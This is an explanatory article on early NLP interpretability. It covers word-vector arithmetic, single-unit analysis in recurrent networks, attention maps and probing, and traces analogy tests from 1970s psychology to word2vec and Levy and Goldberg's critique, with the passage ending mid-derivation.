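# Early interpretability of word embeddings, neurons and attention maps in NLP, and why the evidence was contested

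## What word vectors, units and attention weights are

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Its applications include translation, search, sorting reviews into favourable and hostile, and now chatbots. During the 2010s most of the field moved to neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers that are adjusted automatically during training. These worked better than earlier programs, but nobody could easily say how they worked, because people can learn very little from looking at a table of a million numbers. Interpretability research is the attempt to make sense of those numbers.

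Between 2013 and 2019, NLP researchers tried to interpret their models in three main ways. They did arithmetic on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. They searched networks for single units with a recognisable role. They also drew maps of attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word counts at some step of a computation. All three methods produced striking results, but later control experiments suggested that the results meant less than they seemed to.

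### Word vectors

The idea behind word vectors is older than the networks that use them. In *Distributional Structure*, the American linguist Harris (1954) defined a word's distribution as the sum of the environments in which it occurs, and argued that differences in meaning go along with differences in distribution. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same sentences, except for odd ones that contain both, such as a sentence explaining that "oculist" is the fancier name. "Oculist" and "lawyer" share only some environments, so they differ in meaning by an amount that roughly corresponds to the difference in their environments. NLP textbooks call this the distributional hypothesis.

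They usually pair it with a slogan from the British linguist Firth (1957), in *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930-1955*: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Firth's example was "ass", which keeps company with "you silly" and "don't be such an". The pairing is a little misleading because the two linguists had quite different theories, as Brunila and LaViolette (2022) show in *What company do words keep?*. Harris wanted a complete description of language that made no appeal to meaning or history. For Firth, habitual neighbours were only one level of meaning among several, and analysis also had to cover the situation, including who is speaking, what objects are around and what effect the words have. Vectors computed from text alone leave out the situation. Harris was also careful about inferring meaning from distribution. Brunila and LaViolette note his example that "bumped into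 a pole" could follow a minor accident or a chance meeting with an East European.

The simplest word vector is a row of counts. Choose some context words, go through a large body of text, and count how often each one falls within a few words of the target. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give these counts from Wikipedia:

| | computer | data | pie |
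|---|---|---|---|
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 5 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 5 |
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 442 |

Each row is a vector of three numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in three-dimensional space. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

$$\cos(v,w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{|v|\,|w|} = \frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles. For "cherry" and "information", the numerator is 2×3325 + 8×3982 + 442×5 = 40,716 and the lengths are about 442 and 5,188, so the cosine is 0.018. For "digital" and "information" it is 0.996. The counts for "information" are about twice those for "digital", but dividing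 by the lengths removes that difference. Without this step, frequent words would get high scores with nearly every other word.

Which words count as similar depends on choices made in building the vectors, such as the size of the context window. Jurafsky and Martin describe an experiment with "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books. When the vectors came from a window of two words on each side, its nearest neighbours were other fictional schools, such as Sunnydale. With five words on each side, they were Dumbledore and Malfoy. A high cosine between two words can therefore mean that they name the same kind of thing or that they belong to the same topic.

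Most of the vectors in the dispute are shorter and harder to interpret than rows of counts. The 2013 program word2vec trains a simple classifier to distinguish a word's real neighbours from randomly drawn words, then keeps the classifier's learned weights as the word vectors. These vectors typically have between 50 and 1,000 coordinates, none with a clear meaning. Researchers therefore looked for meaning in the directions between words, mainly with the offset method, which answers analogy questions by adding and subtracting vectors. Word2vec gives each word only one vector, so "mouse" has the same vector whether the sentence is about a rodent or a computer. Large language models still start from a similar table of token embeddings, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likens to the model's lexicon.

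### Recurrent networks and their units

A set of word vectors carries no information about word order. The standard remedy for much of the 2010s was the recurrent neural network, which processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running list of numbers, the hidden state. At each step it computes

$$h_t = g(U h_{t-1} + W x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the vector of the current word, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state left over from the previous word, $U$ and $W$ are tables of numbers fixed in training, and $g$ is a function that bends the result, often by squeezing it into the range from −1 to 1. The same $U$ and $W$ apply at every step. Since each hidden state feeds into the next, the last one can in principle depend on every word of the text.

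A hypothetical program sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. It runs a recurrent network over the review and passes the last hidden state to a final step that outputs a probability for each label. Suppose the hidden state has four numbers and is (0.1, −0.7, 0.0, 0.3) after the words "hardly a masterpiece". Each of the four positions is a unit, or neuron, and its value at that point is its activation, so the second unit has an activation of −0.7. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of units, and a researcher who studies one unit tracks how a single number changes through a text.

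Plain recurrent networks are poor at retaining information from earlier in a sequence. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with "The flights the airline was canceling were full". To predict "were", a network has to retain the information that "flights" is plural after processing the singular "airline", but in practice hidden states mostly reflect the last few words. Training makes this worse because the signal that corrects the network passes back through many multiplications and often shrinks to nothing.

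The long short-term memory network (LSTM), invented in 1997, adds a second list of numbers, the context vector $c_t$, and controls it with gates. A gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current word and the previous hidden state, that multiplies another list coordinate by coordinate. The update is

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

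Here $\odot$ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, $g_t$ holds candidate new content, and $\tanh$ squeezes values into the range from −1 to 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old value is kept, from almost none when it is near 0 to nearly all when it is near 1. The add gate $i_t$ controls how much new content is added, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the context vector $c_t$ appears in the hidden state $h_t$. A coordinate whose forget gate stays near 1 and whose add gate stays near 0 can hold a value almost unchanged for many words. That makes it at least reasonable to look for single units that track something, such as an open quotation mark. "The activation of a unit" is ambiguous in an LSTM, however, because each unit has one value in $c_t$ and another in $h_t$.

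### Attention weights

In early neural translation one recurrent network compressed the source sentence into its final hidden state, and a second network produced the translation from that single vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed the bottleneck. They kept the hidden state $h_i$ for every source word and let the second network draw on a weighted sum of all of them, with fresh weights for each word of the translation. The calculation gives each position a score $e_i$, turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and adds up:

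$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

The $\alpha_i$ are the attention weights. Softmax makes them positive and sum to 1. Bahdanau and colleagues computed the scores with a small neural network trained along with the rest of the model. The dot product, the same sum of products as in the cosine, is a simpler option. The film-review classifier has no second network, so it can compute its scores by comparing each $h_i$ with one vector learned in training.

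Suppose the whole review is "hardly a masterpiece" and the scores are 1, 0 and 2. Suppose also that each hidden state has two numbers, and that the first is negative when the tone is unfavourable.

| word | score | exp(score) | weight | hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hardly | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (−1, 0) |
| a | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (0, 1) |
| masterpiece | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (−2, 2) |

The exponentials sum to 11.107, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output is 0.245×(−1, 0) + 0.090×(0, 1) + 0.665×(−2, 2), or about (−1.58, 1.42). The first number is well below zero, so the classifier labels the review unfavourable.

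An attention map of this review would shade "masterpiece" darkest. But the weight of 0.665 multiplies a hidden state that, by the third position, already reflects "hardly". Someone who read the weight as applying to the word alone might reach the odd conclusion that "masterpiece" made the classifier call the review unfavourable. Bahdanau and colleagues ran one recurrent network forwards and another backwards and joined their states so that each $h_i$ would summarise the words before and after it, with a focus on those nearby. A weight on position $i$ is therefore a weight on a blend of the sentence, and the map does not show the proportions.

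The map also leaves out the hidden states. If all three were identical, any set of weights would give the same output, because the weights sum to 1. Attention weights are part of the calculation, but how much they matter depends on the hidden states they multiply and on what the network does with the sum afterwards.

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is a transformer, a type of network that uses attention instead of recurrence to move information between positions in a text. Each layer takes one vector per position and passes a new one to the layer above. Within a layer, several attention heads run in parallel, each with its own learned way of scoring positions. For every position, a head computes weights over all the positions in the text and uses them to sum transformed copies of the vectors. A head's weights for a text form an attention map. The smaller of the two original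 BERT models has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 maps for a single sentence. Above the first layer, each vector that a head works on already combines information from multiple positions.

### Present, used, and how the output comes about

Much of the later argument depends on three claims that are easy to confuse: that some information is present in a model, that the model uses it, and that a given process is how the model produces its output. Each claim requires more evidence than the one before, and the film-review classifier illustrates why.

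Suppose an LSTM with 500 units has been trained only to tell good film reviews from bad, and a researcher wants to know whether it also registers that a film is a horror film. She records its final hidden state for several thousand reviews and trains a small second classifier, called a probe, to predict the genre from those 500 numbers. The probe is right 88% of the time. Iyyer's (2024) course slides, *Probing / interpretability*, include in the definition that the model under study gets no further training.

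Whether 88% is a good score depends on the baselines, which are simpler methods or untrained models that show how much of a result needs no special explanation. If four in five reviews are about other genres, always answering "not horror" scores 80%. A probe may also do well on an LSTM with random, untrained weights, because words like "zombie" leave some trace in almost any hidden state. If the same probe scores 85% on such a model, training accounts for at most three points. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, that many early probing methods appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones.

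Even a probe that beats its baselines shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the classifier uses it, a researcher has to intervene by changing something inside the model and observing the effect on the output. The most common intervention is ablation, which means removing a component or setting it to zero or to its average value. If the researcher ablates the units that the probe relied on most and the labels don't change, the genre could be present in the hidden state without influencing the labels.

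Suppose unit 7 has a high activation on favourable reviews and a low one on unfavourable ones. This is again an observation, so the speedometer problem applies. If ablating unit 7 flips 30% of the labels, while ablating a random unit flips 1%, there is good evidence that the classifier uses unit 7. But this doesn't show how the classifier arrives at the label. The unit might respond to words of praise or to a rating such as "9/10" at the end of the review, and telling these apart requires tracing the path from the words to the unit and from the unit to the label. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a stricter school of researchers who accept only a complete causal path from input to output as an explanation of this kind.

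Probes, attention maps and observations of single units can show that information is present in a network and suggest where to look next, but showing that the network uses the information requires an intervention. Neural networks are unusually good subjects for this because, as Saphra and Wiegreffe point out, researchers can intervene on them in ways they cannot on a human brain. Interventions can also mislead. Setting a unit to zero may put the network in a state it never reaches on real text, which is one reason to set the unit to its average value instead. And when an ablation changes nothing, other units may be carrying the same information and compensating for the loss.

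The last two terms, "plausible" and "faithful", describe explanations of single outputs. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it matches what actually produced the output. Suppose the classifier labels the review "Dull plot, wooden acting, 3/10" unfavourable. An explanation that shades "dull" and "wooden" is plausible. Suppose also that deleting both words leaves the label unchanged, but changing "3/10" to "9/10" flips it. An explanation that shades "3/10" is then closer to being faithful. A survey of readers can measure plausibility but not faithfulness, because readers would judge the explanation by how they themselves would have rated the film. NLP researchers came to insist on this distinction mostly after 2019, and a good deal of the earlier work had relied on plausibility alone.

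## Analogy tests from psychology to word2vec, 1973 to 2014

The arithmetic in "king − man + woman" is forty years older than word2vec and began as a theory of how people reason by analogy. *A Model for Analogical Reasoning* (Rumelhart and Abrahamson, 1973) started from a map of animals by the psychologist Nancy Henley. She had asked people to rate how different 30 common mammals were from each other, pair by pair, on a scale from 0 to 10. A computer program then searched for positions for the animals so that the distances between them matched the ratings. Three dimensions fit the ratings reasonably well and roughly corresponded to size, ferocity and humanness.

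Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that "A is to B as C is to D" holds when the step from A to B has the same length and direction as the step from C to D. The four points then form a parallelogram, so the ideal answer to "A is to B as C is to what?" lies at C + B − A. In their animal analogies, there is rarely an animal at exactly that point, so people should tend to pick the nearest one offered.

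They gave 35 students 30 problems built from randomly drawn animals. For example, the options for "rat is to pig as goat is to ..." were chimpanzee, cow, rabbit and sheep, and the model's answer was cow. Each problem had one option close to the ideal point and three at increasing distances from it. The closest option was the students' first choice 70.9% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

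If the theory is right, answers should depend only on the point the question leads to, not on the particular animals in it. "Gorilla is to deer as bear is to what?" and "beaver is to sheep as dog is to what?" lead to nearly the same point, so people given the same options should choose the same answers. In an experiment with 44 students, this was only approximately true. The answers differed by more than chance would explain, though a few problems accounted for much of the excess.

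In the last experiment, Rumelhart and Abrahamson picked three empty spots on the map for imaginary animals named BOF, DAX and ZUK, and taught 25 students about them using only analogy problems. The students then rated how different each one was from the 30 real mammals, and the ratings correlated at 0.90 or better with distance on the map. A BOF was supposed to lie between an elephant and a camel, and several students described it as camel-sized.

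Rumelhart and Abrahamson didn't think the model was general. They pointed out that Henley's space has no sensible place for the word "animal", because it names a category rather than an animal with a particular size and ferocity. The space was also built from human ratings, so they had found that one kind of human judgement predicts another.

### Two exams for text-based vectors

By the 1990s researchers could build such spaces from text instead of ratings. In *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, Landauer and Dumais (1997) applied latent semantic analysis (LSA) to 4.6 million words from an encyclopedia for young students. They made a table with a row for each of 60,768 words and a column for each of 30,473 passages, and recorded in each cell how often the word occurred in the passage. They took logarithms of the counts and gave less weight to words spread evenly over many passages. Then they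 used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that replaces the 30,473 columns with a few hundred new ones while keeping as much of the original pattern as that number allows. This compression can give two words similar vectors even if they never share a passage, as could happen with "gears" and "brakes" because both appear in passages about cars.

Landauer and Dumais tested the vectors on 80 synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). A typical question asks which of "imposed", "believed", "requested" and "correlated" is closest in meaning to "levied". LSA answered with the option whose vector had the highest cosine with the target's. It scored 51.5 out of 80, or 64.4%. Applicants to US colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 51.6, or 64.5%. (The half point comes from six questions with words missing from the encyclopedia text, which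 earned a quarter point each.)

LSA's score depended heavily on the amount of compression. With about 300 columns it got roughly 53% after a correction for guessing, but only 16% with no compression and 13% with two or three columns. Landauer and Dumais concluded that the model closely mimicked moderately proficient readers in judging similarity of meaning. But a model can solve the same problem as a person, from the same data, in a different way, and they said explicitly that they were not claiming that the brain performs singular value decomposition. The applicants' score was also not an upper limit for automated methods, since a hybrid of several had reached 97.5% on the same questions by 2003.

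*Similarity of Semantic Relations* (Turney, 2006) distinguishes synonym questions, which test whether two words are alike, from analogies, which test whether two pairs of words are related in the same way. One could solve "mason is to stone as carpenter is to wood" from word similarity alone, because masons resemble carpenters and stone resembles wood. In "traffic is to street as water is to riverbed", traffic does not resemble water, and the two pairs share only the relation.

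Turney's method, latent relational analysis, gives a vector to each pair of words. For "quart" and "volume", it searches 50 billion words of web text for short phrases that contain both, such as "quarts in volume" and "volume of milk in quarts". It makes patterns from the words in between, replacing some with wild cards, and counts how often each pair occurs, in either order, with each of the 4,000 most common patterns. It also tries variants, such as "gallon" and "volume", in case the original pair rarely occurs together. It then compresses the counts in the same way as LSA and compares pairs by the cosine of their vectors.

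The test was a set of 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, with five options each. Turney's *Measuring Semantic Similarity by Latent Relational Analysis* (2005) reports 210 right answers, 160 wrong and four skipped, a score of about 56%. College-bound high school seniors average about 57% on verbal SAT questions, and the difference is not statistically significant. Turney had already made the comparison in the title of a 2004 report, *Human-Level Performance on Word Analogy Questions by Latent Relational Analysis*.

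A more informative comparison is with Turney's baselines, which ignored the relation within each pair and averaged the similarity of the pairs' first words with that of their second words. The best baseline scored 35%, where guessing gives 20%. A method with no measure of relations therefore achieved 15 of the 36 percentage points that latent relational analysis gained over guessing. Turney concluded that the exam contained enough easy analogies of the mason-and-carpenter type for such a method to beat chance, but not enough for it to match a relational one.

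### The offset method

In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) returned to the parallelogram and to one vector per word. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next word of a text. During training, the network also learned an input vector for each word, and they kept only these vectors.

They noticed that the difference between "apples" and "apple" was close to the difference between "cars" and "car". If that is so in general, one can answer "a is to a* as b is to what?" by adding the difference between a* and a to b and looking for the closest word:

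$$b^* = \underset{x \in V \setminus \{a,\,a^*,\,b\}}{\arg\max}\ \cos(x,\ a^* - a + b)$$

The predicted answer is the word x in the vocabulary V, excluding the three words in the question, whose vector has the highest cosine with a* − a + b. This exclusion is the input-exclusion rule. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) mentions it in a parenthesis when describing the search.

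A small example with invented numbers shows the steps. Suppose every vector has two coordinates, and that the first tends to be high for words from royal contexts and the second for words from female ones. Let "man" be (1, 2), "woman" (1, 3) and "king" (6, 2). Then

$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} = (6,2) - (1,2) + (1,3) = (6,3)$$

No word has the vector (6, 3), so the next step is to compute its cosine with every word in a five-word vocabulary:

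| word | vector | cosine with (6, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| king | (6, 2) | 0.990 |
| queen | (5, 4) | 0.978 |
| palace | (7, 1) | 0.949 |
| man | (1, 2) | 0.800 |
| woman | (1, 3) | 0.707 |

For "queen", the numerator is 6×5 + 3×4 = 42 and the lengths are √45 and √41, so the cosine is 42/42.95, or 0.978. "King" has a higher cosine, but the input-exclusion rule removes the question words "king", "man" and "woman". Of the two words left, "queen" is closer than "palace", so it is the answer.

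Mikolov, Yih and Zweig tested the method on 8,000 questions about the grammatical forms of adjectives ("good" is to "best" as "smart" is to "smartest"), nouns ("dog" is to "dog's" as "cat" is to "cat's") and verbs ("work" is to "worked" as "accept" is to "accepted"). The vectors got almost 40% right. Turney's 56% is higher, but the SAT offers five options, while here the answer could be any word in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The method also doesn't need text in which the two words of a pair appear together, or a network trained on analogies.

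### Word2vec and the Google test set

The recurrent network took about eight weeks to train on one processor. Mikolov and colleagues, by then at Google, wanted vectors that would do better on analogy questions and could be trained on far more text. They removed the hidden layer, which takes up most of the computing time, and proposed two designs that became the program word2vec. The continuous bag-of-words model (CBOW) predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, and skip-gram predicts the neighbours from the word.

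Skip-gram gives each word w two vectors, $v_w$ for its role as the current word and $v'_w$ for its role as a neighbour. In its basic form it would have to compute a probability for every word in the vocabulary at each step, which is too slow. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced this with negative sampling. For each word w and each real neighbour c, the program draws k random words $n_1, \dots, n_k$ and nudges the vectors so as to increase

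$$\log \sigma(v'_c \cdot v_w) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-v'_{n_i} \cdot v_w)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term grows when the dot product with the real neighbour is large, and the others grow when the dot products with the random words are small. If "queen" and "king" have many neighbours in common, training pulls their vectors towards the same set of neighbour vectors, and they end up close together.

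Two adjustments mattered. The program draws the random words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power of 3/4, so a word that is 100 times as common as another comes up about 32 times as often. It also skips most occurrences of very common words, because seeing "France" next to "Paris" is much more informative than seeing it next to "the". The probability of skipping a word that makes up a fraction f of the text is $1 - \sqrt{t/f}$, where t is typically 0.00001, so the program skips about 97% of the occurrences of a word that makes up 1% of the text. With these methods, one machine could train on more than 100 billion words in a day.

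To compare designs, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues wrote a larger set of analogy questions, usually called the Google test set. It has 19,544 questions in 14 categories. Five categories, with 8,869 questions, are semantic: common capitals, all capitals, currencies, American cities and their states, and male and female terms such as "brother" and "sister". The other nine, with 10,675 questions, are syntactic and cover forms such as plurals, past tenses and comparatives. The researchers listed word pairs for each category by hand and then combined the pairs into questions, so 68 American cities yielded about 2,500 questions. An answer is correct only if it exactly matches the expected word, so synonyms are marked wrong.

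The percentages of correct answers were as follows. The first four rows use the same training text.

| vectors | numbers per word | training words | semantic | syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recurrent network | 640 | 320 million | 9% | 36% |
| feed-forward network | 640 | 320 million | 23% | 53% |
| CBOW | 640 | 320 million | 24% | 64% |
| skip-gram | 640 | 320 million | 55% | 59% |
| CBOW | 1,000 | 6 billion | 57.3% | 68.9% |
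| skip-gram | 1,000 | 6 billion | 66.1% | 65.1% |

The simpler designs did better than the networks they replaced, and skip-gram led by a large margin on the semantic questions. But the semantic score mostly measures performance on geography. Based on the category sizes in Linzen's *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016), capitals and American states make up 7,497 of the 8,869 semantic questions, or 85%. Male and female terms, the category of the famous example, account for 506.

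Mikolov and colleagues also printed a table of sample answers. Given "Japan" and "sushi", the method returned "bratwurst" for Germany, "tapas" for France and "pizza" for the USA. Given "big" and "bigger", it returned "colder" for "cold" but "larger" for "small". Given "Microsoft" and "Ballmer", the surname of its chief executive, it returned "Jobs" for Apple and "Yahoo" for Google. They estimated that the table would score about 60% by exact match. Nearly all the wrong answers are still on the right topic. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one, raised accuracy on the test set by about ten percentage points.

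In the paper on phrases, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues found that adding two word vectors also gave meaningful results. "Russia" plus "river" was close to "Volga River", and "Germany" plus "capital" was close to "Berlin". They explained this by noting that a skip-gram vector represents the contexts a word is likely to occur in. The vector is related to the logarithm of those likelihoods, so adding two vectors roughly corresponds to multiplying two sets of likelihoods. Only contexts that are likely for both words get a high product. If "Volga River" often appears in sentences with "Russian" and "river", its vector will be close to their sum.

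### The offset as a sum of similarities

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, asked how much of this came from neural networks at all. They began with a piece of school algebra. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig had scaled every vector to length 1, and for such vectors the cosine is just the dot product. The cosine between a candidate x and the point a* − a + b is therefore

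$$\cos(x,\ a^* - a + b) = \frac{x \cdot a^* - x \cdot a + x \cdot b}{\lVert a^* - a + b \rVert}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it has no effect on which one wins. Choosing the word closest to a* − a + b is the same as choosing the word with the highest value of

$$\cos(x, a^*) - \cos(x, a) + \cos(x, b)$$

"King − man + woman" is therefore a search for a word that is similar to "king", similar to "woman" and not similar to "man". The method never represents the relation between "man" and "woman" separately. This makes Turney's distinction between similar words and similar relations look much less sharp, since the offset method captures the relation by adding and subtracting three word similarities.

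The sum also explains a typical mistake. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", the method answered "Mosul", another Iraqi city. These are the similarities from one of Levy and Goldberg's two sets of vectors:

| candidate | to England | to London | to Baghdad | sum | product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

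"Iraq" is more similar to "England" than "Mosul" is, as it should be, because both are countries. But the numbers in that column are tiny, and the similarity to "Baghdad" swamps them. Levy and Goldberg's remedy was to multiply and divide instead of adding and subtracting:

$$\frac{\cos(x, a^*)\,\cos(x, b)}{\cos(x, a) + 0.001}$$

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. With multiplication, the ratio between two similarities matters rather than their difference, and 0.049 is more than one and a half times 0.031. "Iraq" now has the highest score, as the last column of the table shows. Cosines between neural vectors can be negative, so Levy and Goldberg first shifted all of those similarities into the range from 0 to 1.

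The main experiment compared skip-gram with vectors that involve no neural network. Levy and Goldberg trained both kinds on the same 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. The skip-gram vectors had 600 numbers each. The others were a refined version of the rows of counts that linguists had used for decades, with a column for every word of the vocabulary in each of four positions, up to two places before or after the target. That makes about 758,000 columns, nearly all of them zero for any given word. Each cell held the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of word w and context c,

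$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \log \frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

which is the logarithm of how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. Levy and Goldberg replaced negative values with zero.

| scoring | vectors | 2013 grammar questions | Google test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum | skip-gram | 54.0% | 62.7% |
| sum | counts | 29.0% | 45.1% |
| product | skip-gram | 59.1% | 66.7% |
| product | counts | 56.8% | 68.2% |

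Skip-gram scored much higher than the count-based vectors with the original scoring method, but with the multiplicative method the count-based vectors nearly matched it on the grammar questions and did slightly better on the Google set. Most of the neural vectors' apparent advantage had therefore come from the scoring method. Levy and Goldberg concluded that the neural network preserved patterns already present in the table of counts remarkably well, rather than discovering new ones. In separate work in 2014, they proved that skip-gram with negative sampling implicitly factorises a table of PMI values.

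The two kinds of vectors succeeded on partly different questions, however. Both were right on the same 54% of questions, and each was right on another 11% or so that the other got wrong. Count vectors did better on capitals, with 99% against 91% for the common ones, and skip-gram did better on past tenses, with 66% against 49%. Both scored 15% or less on currencies.

Both methods often repeated particular wrong answers. In the questions on cities and states, skip-gram wrongly returned "Fresno" 82 times. The count-based vectors returned "who" as a past tense 138 times. Wrong answers that came up ten or more times within a category made up 39% of skip-gram's errors and 49% of the count-based vectors' errors. This repetition is hard to reconcile with the idea that the vectors contain a clean "is located in" step from a city to its state. It fits a search for words generally similar to the right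 ones, in which a few words are similar to everything.

Rows of counts are easier to interpret because every column has a name. Levy and Goldberg multiplied the rows for "woman" and "queen" column by column to see what the two words share. The highest values belonged to the names of historical queens, such as Adeliza and Ketevan. When they sorted the shared contexts by frequency instead, they found "she", "her" and many women's names. For "Berlin" and "Canberra", the shared contexts included embassies and consulates. These vectors therefore represent properties such as being female or being a capital by the words that appear nearby.

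Mikolov, Yih and Zweig had also reported good results on 79 semantic relations from a 2012 competition, in which the task is to rank given word pairs by how well they fit a relation. Levy and Goldberg worked out, and confirmed by writing to them, that those results came from a different formula, which compares only the directions of the two offsets and ignores how far apart the words are. This is arguably a purer test of whether a relation is a direction. On the competition's pairs it scored 45%, against 38% for the usual formula. But when the answer could be any word in the vocabulary, switching to it cut skip-gram's score on the Google set from 62.7% to 14.5%, and the score for count-based vectors fell below 1%. Many words unrelated to royalty lie in roughly the right direction from "king", and the usual formula excludes them by also requiring similarity to "king".

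### What the authors claimed and what readers concluded

In the word2vec papers, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues presented the analogy questions mainly as a way to compare training methods. They expected vectors with higher scores to be more useful in applications such as translation and search, but did little to test this. Zhu and de Melo (2020), in *Sentence Analogies*, describe the analogy test as one of the most common ways to assess word vectors.

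Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues went further. They wrote of "precise analogical reasoning" and suggested that simple arithmetic on the vectors could yield "a non-obvious degree of language understanding". They used a plot of countries and capitals, in which the lines joining each pair run roughly parallel, to illustrate the model's ability to "automatically organize concepts". This was a fair point, since nobody had told the program what a capital is. But the same team had other evidence that should have made them more cautious about claiming understanding. In a test with 1,040 sentences, each with a missing word and five options, skip-gram alone scored 48%, compared with 49% for a method based on LSA and 55.4% for recurrent networks.

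Readers mostly took away a more specific and testable claim than "understanding". Linzen summarises the usual interpretation as saying that the space represents systematic relations between words as consistent offsets, so that a single "male to female" step, for example, works for kings, brothers and actors. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that interest in the geometry of word vectors then grew rapidly. Yet a high score on the Google test set doesn't establish the consistent-offset interpretation. Levy and Goldberg's algebra shows that a word can be chosen as the answer because it is similar to two of the question words and dissimilar to the other, whether or not its offset matches.

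It was even less clear what the results showed about how a language model works. In Rumelhart and Abrahamson's experiments, people solved the analogies, and the parallelogram was a theory of how they did it. In 2013 the researchers did the subtraction themselves, on vectors taken from a network. The test could show that the vectors contained information about gender or capitals, but not that the recurrent network used this information to predict the next word, let alone by adding and subtracting vectors.

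## Why co-occurrence counts produce parallelograms

Word2vec learns only from which words occur near each other, and nothing in its training concerns analogies. If "king − man + woman" lands near "queen", the reason should be visible in the co-occurrence counts.

### What skip-gram learns from the counts

In this made-up example, four words have 1,000 neighbours between them, and every neighbour is one of four context words.

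| | throne | his | her | street | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 8 | 224 | 56 | 112 | 400 |
| woman | 6 | 42 | 168 | 84 | 300 |
| king | 32 | 112 | 28 | 28 | 200 |
| queen | 16 | 14 | 56 | 14 | 100 |
| total | 62 | 392 | 308 | 238 | 1,000 |

"Throne" makes up 6.2% of all neighbours, so by chance "king" would have it as a neighbour 12.4 times out of 200. The actual count is 32, which is 2.58 times as many. The PMI of "king" and "throne" is the natural logarithm of 2.58, or 0.95. "Man" has "throne" as a neighbour 8 times where chance predicts 24.8, which gives a PMI of −1.13. The same calculation for every cell gives this table:

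| | throne | his | her | street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | −1.13 | 0.36 | −0.79 | 0.16 |
| woman | −1.13 | −1.03 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| king | 0.95 | 0.36 | −0.79 | −0.53 |
| queen | 0.95 | −1.03 | 0.60 | −0.53 |

Skip-gram with negative sampling never computes such a table, but Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that its training pushes it towards one. Suppose the program draws k = 5 random words for each real neighbour. For "king" it draws 1,000 random words, of which about 62 are "throne". It therefore meets the pair "king, throne" 32 times as a real example and 62 times as a random one, and the best it can do is to give the pair a 32/94, or 34%, probability of being real. That probability is σ of the dot product of the two vectors, and σ(x) is 0.34 when x is log(32/62), or −0.66. For any word w and context word c, the best value is

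$$v_w \cdot v'_c = \text{PMI}(w,c) - \log k$$

which for "king" and "throne" is 0.95 − 1.61. If one stacks all the word vectors in one table and all the neighbour vectors in another, the product of the two tables is the PMI table with log k subtracted from every cell. Mathematicians call this factorising a shifted PMI matrix.

The result depends on some idealisations. Each dot product must be able to reach its best value independently of the others, which in general takes about as many dimensions as there are words. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, and their vectors had at most 1,000 numbers. With so few dimensions the program can't fit every pair exactly, and it fits frequent pairs best because errors on them add more to the loss. The proof also assumes that the program draws random words in proportion to their frequency, rather than to their frequency raised to the 3/4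 power, though one can adjust the definition of PMI to match. A pair that never occurs together has a PMI of minus infinity, which no vectors can reproduce.

Levy and Goldberg found that, with k = 1, trained vectors fell short of the best possible value of the training objective by 31.4% when they had 100 dimensions and by 7.4% when they had 1,000. Rows of PMI values with the negatives set to zero were almost exactly optimal. On analogies, these rows did better than skip-gram on the Google test set (65.5% against 54%) but worse on the 2013 grammar questions (44.5% against 59%). So the factorisation describes skip-gram's objective well, but the way trained vectors depart from the optimum also affects their scores.

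### From equal ratios to a parallelogram

"Throne" makes up 16% of the neighbours of "king" and 2% of those of "man", so it is eight times as likely near "king". It is also eight times as likely near "queen" as near "woman". "Street" is half as likely near "king" as near "man", and half as likely near "queen" as near "woman". For "his" and "her", both ratios are 1. Every context word c in the example therefore satisfies

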